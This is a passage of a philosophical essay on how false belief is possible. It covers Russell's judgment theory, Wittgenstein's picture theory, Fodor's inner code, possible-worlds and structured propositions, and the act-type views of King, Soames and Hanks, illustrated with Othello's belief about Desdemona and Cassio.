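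One response is to accept that there are many relations of believing. Van der Schaar points out that Russell needs a different judging predicate for each number of terms. But then it is unclear why we call all these relations believing, or how "Othello believes everything Iago says" can cover simple and complicated beliefs at once. A better response, which Felappi attributes to Wrinch, is that believing is one relation that takes a variable number of terms. Conspiring is such a relation, since two people can conspire together, and so can ten. The comparison is limited, because all the conspirators are related to the plot in the same way, whereas the terms of a belief have different roles.

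Wrinch also had a proposal about those jobs. When Inge believes that if Adrian comes, Beatrix goes, the terms of her judgment include a form, "if *x* does *f*, then *y* does *g*", and an assignment of Adrian, coming, Beatrix and going to its four gaps. Denials and general beliefs have other forms. Defenders of the constituents view can therefore offer an account of Frege's jurors, who all understand that if the accused was in Rome, he didn't commit the murder. The jurors are related to a form and to the things that fill its gaps. None of them has to judge that the accused was in Rome, and the "if" clause need not name a false proposition.

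The drawback is that a form and an assignment together contain everything a proposition was supposed to contain, in the right order, and determine when the belief is true. Wrinch insisted that a form is "a very colourless thing indeed" and has no propositional unity, which is true of the form by itself. But once every gap has something assigned to it, the account differs from the whole-proposition view only on whether the believer is related to one thing or to several.

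### The subordinate verb

Russell himself came to doubt that loving could be a term like the others. Griffin finds the change in the 1913 manuscript. In the chapter Russell was writing when Wittgenstein visited in May, he says it is "probably a mistake" to put a relation on a level with the things it relates. In the next chapter he treats the difference as obvious, though he has given no argument for it. In his 1918 lectures on logical atomism, he says that nobody can put the subordinate verb, "loves" in our example, "on a level with its terms as an object term in the belief".

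This revives the difficulty about false propositions made of things. If loving relates Desdemona to Cassio in Othello's belief, the belief is true, and if it does not, he has only a list in mind. Russell said in 1918 that the verb seems to relate Desdemona and Cassio but does not, even though it occurs as a verb should. That describes what a solution would have to allow for without providing one. In 1919 he called the theory "impossible" for a different reason. He no longer thought that experience reveals a self that does the judging, and without a self the judging relation lacks its first term.

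The most promising reply is that Othello *uses* loving in a way in which he doesn't use Desdemona. Lebens gives this reply in *Bertrand Russell and the Nature of Propositions* (2017), the first book-length defence of the theory. According to Lebens, Othello predicates loving of Desdemona and Cassio, in that order, and each relation has a rule for what predicating it amounts to. Loving can be predicated only of two further terms, and the resulting judgment is true if and only if the first loves the second. Loving therefore functions as a verb in Othello's thought without having to relate Desdemona to Cassio in the world. The rules also exclude nonsense, because there is none for predicating Iago, and they connect the order of the terms to the conditions under which the belief is true, which the 1912 answer to the order problem did not do.

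Lebens gives up generality, since each relation, such as pitying or being taller than, needs its own rule. One may also ask whether these rules explain how predicating gives a judgment its truth conditions or merely list the results. Russell had conflated a relation's holding between two people with somebody's applying it to them, and the rules do at least separate the two.

### The revival, and truths nobody has thought of

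Besides Lebens, the theory has several other recent defenders. Felappi's list includes Michael Jubien, in *Propositions and the Objects of Thought* (2001), and Friederike Moltmann. Moltmann addresses the objection that people say they believe *propositions*, and that two people can believe the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answers that talk of propositions is about *attitudinal objects*. An attitudinal object, such as Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio, consists roughly in a person's having a certain attitude to certain things in a certain order, and it exists only if the person has that attitude to them.

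That object is Othello's alone, so Moltmann loosens the conditions to explain agreement. For Othello to believe what Iago believes, the relevant object is that *some agent of a certain kind* believes it. Accepting and denying have little in common beyond having the thing in mind, so for Othello to accept what Desdemona denies, the attitude has to be even more general, and Moltmann calls it "entertaining".

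Somebody must have the attitude, however thin it becomes. So there is no attitudinal object for the truth about the pebbles on Brighton beach that nobody has thought of, or for the many combinations with "and" that nobody has made. Moltmann could fall back on Russell's position that there is a fact about the pebbles but no truth. That avoids inconsistency, but it makes "There are truths nobody will ever think of" false, even though it seems like common sense.

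Lebens can better account for truths that no one has judged, because Desdemona, loving and Cassio exist whether or not anyone thinks of them together. He calls things in an order a *vector*, and says that a vector is true in a derivative sense if it and the world are such that anyone who judges it judges truly. The number of pebbles, the relation *being the number of*, and the pebbles would then form a true vector, although no one has ever judged it.

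If the definition concerns only people who actually judge the vector, then any vector that nobody judges passes the test, including those that give the wrong number of pebbles. If it concerns what *would* happen if somebody judged the vector, it gives the wrong result for the time before there was life. It was true then that nobody had any beliefs, but anyone who had believed this would have been mistaken. Lebens would have to say that we assess the imagined judgment against the world as it is without the person who makes it. That seems a reasonable repair, though it makes truth for vectors that nobody judges less simple than truth for propositions.

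In his review of Lebens's *Bertrand Russell and the Nature of Propositions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hanks objects that a vector is several things, so there is no single thing to be true. He thinks this is fatal to any theory of Russell's kind. Whoever judges that Donald loves Melania also judges it to be true that Donald loves Melania, so what one judges must be the sort of thing that can be true. Likewise, one can deny only what is true or false, and nobody can deny two people and a relation. Hanks accepts that *predicating* relates a thinker to several things, but he holds that judging and believing relate a thinker to a proposition.

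Pincock's defence of Russell, as Connelly describes it, contains a reply to this. On the 1913 theory, the judgment is true or false, and its terms do not have to be. Hanks's examples do not refute that. "It is true that Donald loves Melania" contains a sentence after "that", but, as Prior's way of dividing such sentences made clear, it takes a further argument to show that the sentence names something. The examples do show that the constituents view departs from how people talk. We say that what Othello believes is false, and a defender of the view has to explain this in terms of Othello's believing it.

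Van der Schaar thinks all these repairs begin in the wrong place. Russell describes Othello's judging from outside, as an event that relates a mind to some objects. His 1913 formulas for judging and understanding differ only in their first letter, and he does not explain how judging something differs from merely understanding it. She argues that one must explain what it is to assert "Desdemona loves Cassio" oneself before explaining what it is for Othello to believe it. The complaint about the two formulas is fair, but it applies equally to a whole-proposition theorist who says only that judging and understanding are two different relations to the same proposition.

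Lebens also holds that in judging, Othello uses Desdemona to represent herself and Cassio to represent himself. Lebens wants the mind to be in direct contact with the things it thinks about. Hanks replies that a speaker who uses the name "Desdemona" is talking about Desdemona, not the name, and that a thinker could use a mental representation in the same way. Othello would then combine his representations of Desdemona, loving and Cassio, which he could do whether or not she loves anyone.

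## Belief as a picture or sentence in the mind

If Othello combines representations of Desdemona, loving and Cassio, as Hanks suggests, his belief consists in something inside him that misrepresents the world. Philosophers call whatever carries a content, such as an image, a sentence or a brain state, that content's *vehicle*. In Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Ramsey separates the mental factors of the judgment that Caesar was murdered, such as words or images in the thinker's mind, from its objective factors, such as Caesar and murder. The whole-proposition view and the constituents view disagree about the objective factors, while a third kind of view explains false belief by the mental ones. Othello's words or images exist whether or not Desdemona loves Cassio, so nothing false has to exist outside him.

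### A traffic accident in miniature

Wittgenstein found the best-known version of this view while serving in the Austrian army. On 29 September 1914 he wrote in his notebooks (*Tagebücher 1914-1916*) that in a proposition we put a world together experimentally, as when a Paris court used dolls to represent a car accident. He added that the nature of truth ought to follow from this at once, if he were not blind. Sterrett, in *Pictures, Models and Measures*, reproduces a sketch from a Paris magazine of that year of a lawyer using a model bus and dolls in this way. She also notes that the German word *Bild*, usually translated as "picture", covers three-dimensional models too.

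Suppose a car and a bus have collided. A lawyer uses a toy car and a toy bus to represent them, and he puts the toy car ahead of the toy bus to show that the car was in front. The bus was actually in front, so his model is false. But the toys exist, the toy car is ahead of the toy bus, and the real car and bus exist too. There is no fact of the real car being ahead of the real bus, and the model neither contains such a fact nor has any relation to one.

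According to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, the elements of a picture stand for objects, and the fact that the elements are combined in a certain way represents that the objects are combined in the same way. A picture is therefore a fact, not a collection of things. If the lawyer tips the toys back into their box, he still has one toy for each vehicle, but he no longer represents anything about the accident.

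This solves the order problem. If the lawyer swaps the toys, the same parts form a different fact, which models the bus being ahead of the car. Russell had tried to explain the order of a belief by the relation of loving, by the relation of believing, and by people's roles in a complex, whereas Wittgenstein explains it by the arrangement of the signs.

His account also avoids Russell's difficulty about the verb, which seemed either to make Othello's belief true or to leave him with a mere list. In the lawyer's model, the relation holds between the toys, and in a sentence it holds between names. According to the *Tractatus*, the fact that "a" stands in a certain relation to "b" says that *a* has the relation R to *b*, and we should not say that the complex sign "aRb" does so. In "Desdemona loves Cassio", one name comes before "loves" and the other comes after it, whoever Desdemona loves. "Loves"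 is not a third name in a list, because it relates the two names.

Wittgenstein held that thoughts, like sentences, are pictures. If so, Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio because elements in his mind are arranged in a way that represents her as loving him. In a letter of 1919, Wittgenstein told Russell that a thought must have constituents corresponding to words, but that he didn't know what they were and that finding out was a matter for psychology. Plato had described thought as silent speech, also without saying what its constituents are.

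Not every arrangement of words or objects expresses a claim, though. "Cassio" may come before "Desdemona" on a guest list, and a toy car may stand ahead of a toy bus in a shop window, but nobody uses these arrangements to claim anything. The *Tractatus* says that "the thinking of the sense of the proposition" connects a sentence with a possible situation. That is plausible for sentences on paper. But if a thought is itself a picture, it can't get its sense from a further act of thinking without starting a regress.

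### What a picture shares with what it depicts

Wittgenstein thought that a picture must have something in common with what it depicts, which he called its *form of representation*. This is the possibility that the things depicted are combined in the same way as the picture's elements. Toys can represent the positions of vehicles because one toy, like one vehicle, can be ahead of another. A picture does not have to look like what it depicts. A musical score and the groove of a gramophone record don't look like a symphony, but there are rules for getting the symphony from either.

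The shared form is supposed to exclude nonsense. Wittgenstein had complained that Russell's theory allowed someone to judge that the table penholders the book. If we try to represent this by putting a toy penholder between a toy table and a toy book, we represent only where a penholder is. However we arrange the toys, they will be in positions that a table, a penholder and a book could be in. In October 1914 Wittgenstein wrote that we can put things together in a proposition differently from how they are actually related, but cannot put together anything illogical.

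With words it seems easier to break the rules, since anyone can write "this table penholders the book". Wittgenstein would answer that nobody has given "penholders" a meaning as a verb. In the *Tractatus* he considers the sentence "Green is green", where the first word is somebody's name and the last is an adjective. He counts these as two different symbols that look alike. In the same way, the "penholders" in the nonsense sentence only looks like the noun we know. Whoever writes the sentence has made marks without judging anything, so we don't need a rule to forbid the judgment. This is a good answer, but it relies on our rules for using words and leaves open what makes part of a thought work as a name or as a verb.

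Wittgenstein's forms also differ from the logical form in Russell's 1913 theory, which was the general fact that something has some relation to something. Hochberg (2000), in *Propositions, Truth, and Belief*, points out that there could be no such form unless some things actually were related. Wittgenstein had once thought something similar, but in the *Tagebücher* he objects that a proposition needs no precedent. If the only two simple propositions were that a certain thing is red and that it is round, and the first was false, he asks why the first should make sense only if the second were true. So for Wittgenstein the form is a possibility that doesn't depend on any other fact of the same kind.

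### Russell on believing that today is Tuesday

When Russell gave up his own theory of judgment, he had no replacement. In *Russell on Propositions*, Alford-Duguid and Amijee quote his requirement that, in any replacement, the proposition must not enter into the belief as an independent thing. A theory of inner pictures can meet both this condition and his condition about the verb. In *On Propositions* (1919), having also given up the judging self, Russell held that a belief consists of images or words that occur together with a feeling of belief.

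Russell now used "proposition" for these images and words themselves. In *The nature of propositions*, Ramsey instead calls Russell's word-propositions "sentences" and keeps "proposition" for what sentences stand for, if they stand for anything. Ramsey's usage is clearer because it distinguishes the images and words from their content.

Russell's simplest example, in lectures published in 1921, is a memory of a room, made up of an image of a window to the left of an image of a door. The memory is true if the window is to the left of the door, so that the things stand in the same relation as their images. Russell saw that few beliefs are like this. A person can believe that Caesar lived 2,000 years before Foch, the French general of the First World War, without waiting 2,000 years between imagining one and imagining the other. And in "Socrates precedes Plato", a word stands for the relation,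 just as words stand for the two men. Wittgenstein can accept these cases more easily, since he requires only a rule that connects the picture with what it depicts.

In Russell's more distinctive account of falsehood, true and false beliefs are both related to real facts. Suppose somebody believes that today is Tuesday. If it is Tuesday, that fact makes the belief true. If it is Wednesday, the fact that today is not Tuesday makes the belief false. Russell says metaphorically that a true belief points towards its fact and a false belief points away from it. Somebody who believes that today is *not* Tuesday is related to the same fact, but his belief points the other way. Russell credits Wittgenstein with the idea.

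This gives false beliefs something to be related to without any objective falsehoods. But, as with Ramsey's similar suggestion, we cannot say how a belief is related to the facts until we know whether it is true. Russell therefore restated it with an "if". The meaning of "today is Tuesday" consists in pointing towards the fact that today is Tuesday, if that is a fact, and away from the fact that today is not Tuesday, if that is a fact. The sentence then means the same thing on every day of the week.

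The restatement is an improvement, but the pointing then explains much less. Something must already connect the belief with Tuesday rather than Friday, or nothing would determine which facts it points towards. Wittgenstein warns against a mistake of this kind in the *Tractatus*. People who overlook that a proposition has a sense independently of the facts, he says, may take truth and falsehood to be two relations of equal standing between signs and things. He argues that we could not communicate just as well with false propositions, even if everyone knew that we meant them to be false. If we all used "It is Tuesday" to mean that it isn't, the sentence would be true on a Wednesday.

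### How can a picture say that something is not so?

We can picture a window to the left of a door or to the right of it. But as Russell noticed, we cannot form an image that shows only that the window is *not* to the left, because an image of it on the right also shows where it is.

Russell suggested that we can think the window is not on the left by disbelieving an image of it on the left. This works only when the denial is the whole thought. A juror can think that if the accused was not in Rome, he is guilty, without disbelieving that the accused was in Rome. The "not" must therefore be part of what the juror thinks, rather than an attitude he takes to a picture.

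The lawyer might instead lay a red cross over his model to show that the vehicles were not in those positions. The cross is as real as the toys, but it doesn't stand for anything that was in the street. Wittgenstein calls it his fundamental thought that logical words such as "not" don't stand for objects either. One of his reasons is that a sentence negated twice says the same as the original sentence. If "not" named an object, the doubly negated sentence should mention something that the original does not.

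For Wittgenstein, "not" reverses the sense of a proposition. The lawyer's model marks out a range of possible situations, those in which the car was ahead, and the cross means that the real situation lies outside that range. We have to understand the model before we can understand it with the cross. Other logical words also work by selecting possibilities. If the lawyer says that the car was ahead or the bus had no lights, each claim may be true or false, which gives four combinations, and "or" excludes only the one in which both are false.

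So this theory, unlike Russell's, needs neither an extra term for each "not" or "or" in a belief nor a special negative fact to make a denial true. Russell accepted such facts. When asked at a lecture to define one, he answered that he could not give a general definition if "negativeness is an ultimate" (*Logic and Knowledge*). For Wittgenstein, the same reality corresponds to a proposition and to its denial. That seems right about the accident, since the positions of the two vehicles settle whether the model is correct, with or without the cross.

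But the cross is not part of a picture in the way the toys are. Wittgenstein's comparison with models explains the simplest propositions, and he needs rules for everything people build out of them. "Everyone" and "someone" also depend on grammar more than on picturing. The *Tractatus* argues that adding a mark for generality to a sentence would not be enough, because the notation must also show which part of the sentence is general and how far the generality extends.

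### Sentences in an inner code

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking is a kind of computation that the brain carries out on sentences in an inner code, which is not English or any other spoken language. On this view, Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio if he has an inner sentence with that content and it has the effects that beliefs have, such as leading him to draw conclusions and, together with his desires, to act. When he was only wondering whether Desdemona loved Cassio, he had the same sentence in mind, but it had different effects. This partly explains how judging differs from merely understanding, a difference that Russell's formulas of 1913 did not explain.

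Fodor kept Wittgenstein's idea that the parts of the vehicle stand for things and that their arrangement helps determine what the whole represents. He later used this idea as evidence for the inner code. People who can think that Desdemona loves Cassio can also think that Cassio loves Desdemona, as we should expect if they build both thoughts from the same parts. But he didn't require the vehicle to share a form with what it represents. An inner "not" can simply be a symbol that affects which conclusions the thinker draws.

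Giving up the shared form also makes it easier to explain belief in something impossible. The *Tractatus* says that whatever is thinkable is possible, which makes it hard to understand how anyone can believe that seven and five make eleven, since there is no possible situation for that thought to picture. But an inner sentence with that content can exist, just as a written one can.

A vehicle may not need parts to be false. In the *Tagebücher* Wittgenstein worries about a code in which the single word "Kilo" means "I am well". Somebody who sends this word when he is ill has surely misled the recipient. Wittgenstein decided that a word could not express a thought, because a thought must have parts. But the example suggests that a simple sign can have truth conditions, at least for people who can explain it in other words. Structure is still the best explanation of how people can understand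 and believe indefinitely many new things, since nobody could learn a separate code word for each.

The parts of an inner sentence also have to stand for something. The lawyer's toy car stands for a certain car because he says it does, and Wittgenstein likewise treated naming as arbitrary. But nobody chose something in Othello's brain to stand for Desdemona, and Othello couldn't have done so himself unless he could already think about her. Any theory of inner pictures or sentences therefore needs a different account of what connects their parts to the world.

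### Are possible arrangements false propositions under another name?

The lawyer's model represents a possible arrangement of the two vehicles, which raises the question of what a possible arrangement is. If it exists even though the car was actually behind the bus, it looks like one of Russell's objective falsehoods. Wittgenstein recognized this difficulty the day after he wrote about the courtroom. "A picture can represent relations that do not exist", he wrote in German, with three exclamation marks, and asked how that was possible.

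Wittgenstein's later answer, in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, was that possibilities belong to things. If a thing can occur in a state of affairs, he says, this possibility must be "written into the thing itself". The car could have been ahead of the bus because of what cars and buses are. So we need only the two vehicles and the ways they can be arranged, not a further arrangement that exists without being actual. The *Tractatus* also says that we can describe a state of affairs but cannot name it. If that is right, the phrase "the arrangement that the model represents" is misleading, because it makes a description look like a name.

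This answer explains how the model can be false, but it doesn't show that we can do without propositions. A witness who says "The car was ahead of the bus" represents the same thing as the lawyer's model does, which it is natural to call a proposition. Someone who explains belief by inner representations can accept this. On Moore's and Russell's early view, Othello could not have had a belief without a proposition to believe. If his belief consists instead in an inner sentence, the proposition may be only a way of classifying that sentence with others that have the same content, much as we classify sticks by their length. Fodor accepted that inner sentences express propositions. Those who agree with him still have to decide whether Othello's inner sentence gets its truth conditions from the proposition it expresses, or whether the proposition has truth conditions only because people have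 thoughts and sentences that represent the world.

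## What propositions are, and how they come to be true or false

Philosophers who hold the whole-proposition view need to say what a false proposition is, and so do those who think that sentences in the mind express propositions. Othello falsely believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. Russell once thought that this proposition consisted of Desdemona, loving and Cassio, but he could not say what held them together if Desdemona did not love Cassio.

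In 1903 Russell tried to analyze the proposition that A differs from B. Its parts seem to be A, difference and B, but these three things side by side are only a list. Adding that A has one relation to difference and B has another only makes the list longer. Russell concluded that "no enumeration of constituents will restore the proposition" (quoted in Scott Soames, *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can’t be Correct*, 2023).

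Jeffrey King (2012), in *Propositional unity*, divides what philosophers call the problem of the *unity of the proposition* into two questions. The first is what combines a proposition's constituents into something more than a collection. The second is how the result comes to have truth conditions, since most combinations of things have none. For example, the state of affairs of King sitting in front of his computer combines a man, a computer and a relation, but it is neither true nor false.

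Frege answered that some senses are "unsaturated". The sense of "loves Cassio" has a gap, and the sense of "Desdemona" fills it. Soames finds this more a metaphor than an explanation. He also thinks Frege's wider doctrine refutes itself. Frege held that no name can stand for what a predicate stands for, so he had to say that "the concept *horse*" does not stand for a concept.

### Sets of possible worlds

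A *possible world* is a complete way things could have been. From the late 1950s, logicians used possible worlds to study necessity, and many came to identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, suppose worlds differ only in whether Desdemona and Cassio love each other.

| World | Does Desdemona love Cassio? | Does Cassio love Desdemona? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
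| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

Suppose Desdemona and Cassio love each other in world 1, only Desdemona loves the other in world 2, only Cassio does in world 3, and neither does in world 4. The proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio is the set {1, 2}, and the proposition that Cassio loves Desdemona is {1, 3}. These sets are different, so the order problem does not arise. If world 4 is the actual world, Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio is false because {1, 2} does not include world 4. The set {1, 2} still exists, just as {3, 4} does, the true proposition that Desdemona does not love Cassio.

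Logical words are easy to explain on this view. "Not" gives the worlds outside a set, "and" gives the worlds that two sets share, and "or" gives the worlds in at least one of them. Someone who thinks that at least one of the two loves the other believes {1, 2, 3}.

In *Cognitive Acts and the Unity of the Proposition*, Jeff Speaks (2019) argues that this view has no special problem about what combines the parts of a proposition, unless we think every set needs such an explanation. But Soames thinks the view fails on King's other question. We could use {1, 2} to represent the actual world as one of those two worlds, but we could equally well use it to represent the actual world as neither of them. Replacing the set with a function that assigns truth to worlds 1 and 2 and falsity to the others doesn't help, Soames says, because without an account of what truth is, the function might as well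 assign the North Pole and the South Pole instead.

A defender can reply that believers do the representing. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker explains belief in terms of how people are disposed to act. Roughly, Othello believes {1, 2} if he tends to act in ways that would get him what he wants if the actual world were 1 or 2. This is a reasonable account of how a belief picks out a set, but it means giving up the idea that the set is true or false by itself, as Soames expects a proposition to be.

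### Believing what could not be so

If a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, then the proposition that seven and five make eleven is the empty set, because it is true in no possible world. The same holds for the propositions that two and two make five and that some bachelor is married. On this view, all three are the same proposition, so anyone who believes one of them believes the others.

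The consequences get worse if people who believe that *p* and *q* also believe that *q*, as Soames and most others assume. There is no world in which seven and five make eleven and Desdemona loves Cassio, so that conjunction is the empty set, like the proposition that seven and five make eleven. Someone who believes that seven and five make eleven therefore believes the conjunction too, and so believes that Desdemona loves Cassio and, by the same reasoning, everything else. It also follows that anyone who believes anything believes every truth of mathematics, because necessary truths hold in every world and adding one to a proposition with "and" leaves the set unchanged.

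Stalnaker's best-known reply is that such beliefs are about sentences. The man who answers "eleven" believes that the sentence "Seven and five make eleven" is true. That sentence would have been true if "eleven" had meant twelve, so the content of his belief is not empty. But on this view a German who gives the same answer has a belief about a German sentence, even though the two men seem to have made the same mistake about numbers. The first man may also know what "seven", "five", "make" and "eleven" mean. The sentence is false in every world where the words have those meanings, so we again have to explain how he fails to see that it is false.

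Another reply is to divide a person's beliefs into separate states. David Lewis writes in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. No world fits all three beliefs, but he never used them all at once, so we can give him several belief states, each with its own non-empty set of worlds. This convincingly explains how people hold conflicting beliefs. It can also help with the man's knowledge of numerals, because he may know what each word means without having put this knowledge together. But on its own it does not explain the belief that seven and five make eleven, because a single state with that content would already have an empty set of worlds.

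Some philosophers therefore add impossible worlds. In one of these, seven and five make eleven but two and two still make four, so the belief that seven and five make eleven differs in content from the belief that two and two make five. Soames argued in the 1980s that distinguishing circumstances more finely in this way does not solve the problem. Suppose an astronomer calls the evening star "Hesperus" and the morning star "Phosphorus", without realising that both are Venus. He believes that "Hesperus" names Hesperus and that "Phosphorus" names Phosphorus. If a name contributes only the thing it stands for, the content of this belief is the set of circumstances in which both words name Venus. In all of these, the two words name the same thing. Adding that claim to his belief rules out no further circumstances, so he must already believe it, even though he has not realised it.

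The argument assumes that "and" and "some" work normally in all circumstances, even impossible ones. One can avoid its conclusion by admitting circumstances in which the two names each name Venus and yet there is nothing that they both name. But if anything can happen in an impossible circumstance, we can tell which circumstances belong to a belief only by looking at the sentence that expresses it, and the circumstances no longer explain the belief's content. Frege would instead deny that a name contributes to a proposition only what it stands for.

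### Ordered lists and relations with gaps

Difficulties like these led Soames and Nathan Salmon to return in the 1980s to propositions with constituents. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997, revised in 2024), the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio would be

⟨⟨Desdemona, Cassio⟩, loving⟩.

The proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio is the ordered list ⟨⟨Desdemona, Cassio⟩, loving⟩, whose first item is itself a list. It is true if and only if ⟨Desdemona, Cassio⟩ is among the pairs whose first member loves the second. Reversing the names gives the proposition that Cassio loves Desdemona, and ⟨NEG, ⟨⟨Desdemona, Cassio⟩, loving⟩⟩ is the denial of the original. False propositions exist because the lists exist whether or not the propositions are true. Impossible beliefs also differ from one another. The belief that seven plus five is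 eleven differs from the belief that two plus two is five because the two lists contain different numbers.

The choice of list seems arbitrary, though. ⟨loving, ⟨Desdemona, Cassio⟩⟩ would have done just as well. For the sentence "Identity is different from difference", Soames writes out eight candidates, using sets as well as lists, and adds two tree diagrams. He thinks the main trouble is that none of them represents anything, rather than that there are too many. The list ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ isn't true or false, and neither is a list of two people and a relation until somebody adopts a rule for reading it. We could read our list as true if Desdemona loves Cassio, or as true if she doesn't. Like the lawyer's toys, it would then represent something because people use it that way. But a proposition is supposed to be what people mean by their signs, not another sign that needs a meaning.

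In other theories, the relation itself holds the proposition together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward Zalta takes the proposition that Ed runs to be Ed's filling the one gap in the property of running. Ed fills this gap even if he never runs. If he does run, the proposition is true, and Zalta says that nothing outside it makes it true. This account allows for false propositions, but it has the same drawback as Russell's view that some propositions are true and others false just as some roses are red and others white.

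Andrew Bacon draws a relation as a box with two holes for the things it relates. We can fill the holes in either order and get the same proposition. The relation has no position among the things in the holes, he says, just as it makes no sense to ask whether California is east or west of Sacramento. So he doesn't have to choose whether a relation such as loving comes first or last. In *A Theory of Structured Propositions* he uses "proposition" for a part of reality, not a way of representing it. He therefore doesn't have to explain how propositions represent, but he has to count false propositions as parts of reality too, which Russell found almost incredible in 1910.

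### King's facts about words

King holds that a proposition is a fact, but a different fact from the one that would make it true. He begins with sentences. In "Dara swims", two words stand in a grammatical relation, and English speakers take this relation to ascribe what the verb stands for to what the name stands for. Speakers of a different language could have interpreted the relation differently, so that "Dara swims" was true if and only if Dara did *not* swim.

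Because English contains the sentence "Dara swims", Dara and swimming are themselves indirectly related. There is a language with a word for each, and its speakers use the grammatical relation between those words to ascribe swimming to Dara. The fact that Dara and swimming are related in this way is, with one addition, what King calls the proposition that Dara swims. The German sentence "Dara schwimmt" relates them in the same way, and so does "I swim" when Dara says it, so speakers of different languages can believe the same proposition.

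This fact does not depend on whether Dara swims. If she does, her swimming is another fact, and it makes the proposition true. If she does not, the proposition still exists but is false. Similarly, there is a language with words for Desdemona, loving and Cassio, and grammar that joins them, even though Desdemona does not love Cassio.

The addition is meant to give the proposition truth conditions. King says speakers interpret the roundabout relation as ascribing swimming to Dara, much as they interpret the grammatical relation in the sentence, and he makes this interpretation part of the fact. They have access to this fact because they use and understand the sentence. They don't need to reflect on it, since they spontaneously take the sentence to be true if and only if Dara swims.

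James Higginbotham complained that King had exchanged one mystery for another. King explains what holds a proposition together by saying that it is a fact, but he does not say what holds a fact together. King admits this, but reasonably replies that anyone who thinks things have properties faces the question about facts anyway, so his account reduces two mysteries to one.

A more serious worry is that King's propositions depend on language. If no language had a suitable sentence, there would be no proposition that Dara swims, so no creature could have believed it before languages existed. Yet it seems that an animal without language can mistake a shadow for a predator.

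### Soames's acts

Soames agrees with King that propositions get their truth conditions from thinkers, but he traces these conditions to thought and perception in general. In *Cognitive Propositions*, Soames (2022) defends his theory partly on the grounds that it allows primitive creatures to believe things even if they cannot think about propositions.

When a person sees or thinks of a ball as red, she predicates redness of it. She does so at a particular time, but other people can perform the same type of act, just as several people can whistle the same tune. For Soames, the proposition that the ball is red is this type of act, and to entertain the proposition is to perform the act. (In *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types* (2023) he calls it a type of event, but the difference matters little here.)

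Everyone who predicates loving of Desdemona and Cassio, in that order, represents her as loving him. Soames says that the type of act also represents her that way, derivatively, much as we call a chess move intelligent because somebody who makes it is playing intelligently. The proposition is false because anyone who performs the act represents Desdemona as loving Cassio, and she does not. Othello therefore unites Desdemona, loving and Cassio by an act he can perform whether or not she loves Cassio. Impossible beliefs are no harder to explain, since a person can predicate a relation of seven, five and eleven that those numbers do not stand in.

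Lebens defends Russell by relying on the same act, but Soames also treats the type of act as a single thing that Othello can believe, Desdemona can deny, and both can call true or false.

For Soames, predicating does not commit anyone to anything, so Othello can do it while only wondering whether Desdemona loves Cassio. To judge that she does, he must also endorse the predication. This makes "or" fairly easy to accommodate. If Othello thinks that either Desdemona loves Cassio or Iago is lying, he entertains two propositions and performs a further operation on them, which represents things as being one way or the other. Soames adds that this operation does not predicate anything of the two propositions, but he does not explain how it represents things this way.

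Acts can also differ when they predicate the same property of the same things. Soames uses a story by the philosopher John Perry, who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag. Perry sees the man in a mirror and thinks "He is making a mess". Then he realises that he is looking at himself and thinks "I am making a mess". On Soames's theory, Perry predicates making a mess of the same man both times. But he may have come to believe a new proposition, because the second thought is a more specific act, in which he thinks of himself in the first person.

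### Hanks and unasserted clauses

Peter Hanks, who took Wittgenstein's objection to Russell to be about unity, thinks neutral predication is impossible. According to the abstract for the Collège de France talk *varieties of cancellation*, his reason is that nothing is true or false unless someone takes a stand on how things are, and taking a stand is asserting or judging. He too holds that a proposition is a type of act of predicating, but in his theory the act already commits the thinker. If Othello predicates loving of Desdemona and Cassio, he has judged that she loves Cassio, and that act is false.

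Hanks holds that an act can be false, odd as that may sound. He points out that when we say somebody truly or falsely stated something, the adverb seems to describe the stating, as "quickly" does. On his view, someone who asks whether Desdemona loves Cassio combines the same three things as someone who judges that she does, but in a questioning way instead of by predicating. He therefore denies that the question and the judgment share a neutral content.

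But "or", "if" and "not" seem to need one. As Hanks notes in *On cancellation*, somebody who asserts an "or" sentence has not asserted its first clause. If Othello says that Desdemona loves Cassio or Iago is lying, he commits himself to neither claim. Hanks's solution is *cancellation*, in which words such as "or" and "if" create a context where a speaker can predicate without thereby asserting or judging anything. A comparison (not Hanks's) is an auction, where raising a hand usually makes a bid but does not do so before the bidding opens.

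King, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, sees a tension in Hanks's account. Hanks explains a proposition's truth conditions by the commitment involved in predicating, but the clauses of an "or" sentence keep their truth conditions even though the commitment is gone. *Force cancellation* (Récanati 2019) reports a related dilemma from Indrek Reiland. If cancelling the assertion undoes the predication, nothing unites the clause, and "or" has no proposition to work on. If the predication survives without commitment, Hanks has accepted Soames's notion of predication.

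Récanati defends Hanks by comparing a cancelled assertion to a simulated one. An actor who says "The house is on fire" on stage simulates an assertion without making one, and a speaker may do something similar with an "if" clause. Hanks himself argues that everyone has to accept cancellation. A declarative sentence is normally associated with assertion, so something about "if" must cancel it. That is plausible about sentences, but it does not show that the assertion was ever part of the proposition. To show that, as Hanks recognises, he needs his claim that neutral contents are incoherent.

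Reiland has tried to keep committed predication without appealing to cancellation. In his view, a person who uses an "if" clause brings a whole proposition to mind as an object without predicating anything. *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation* (2023) objects that people also represent things without committing themselves to anything, and that Reiland needs cancellation to explain such acts.

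Soames seems to have the stronger position in this dispute. Frege's jurors can all understand a false "if" clause that none of them accepts, which counts against the premise that only an act that commits someone to a claim can be false. But Soames treats predicating as basic, so he doesn't explain how an act without that commitment can represent anything.

### Propositions nobody has entertained

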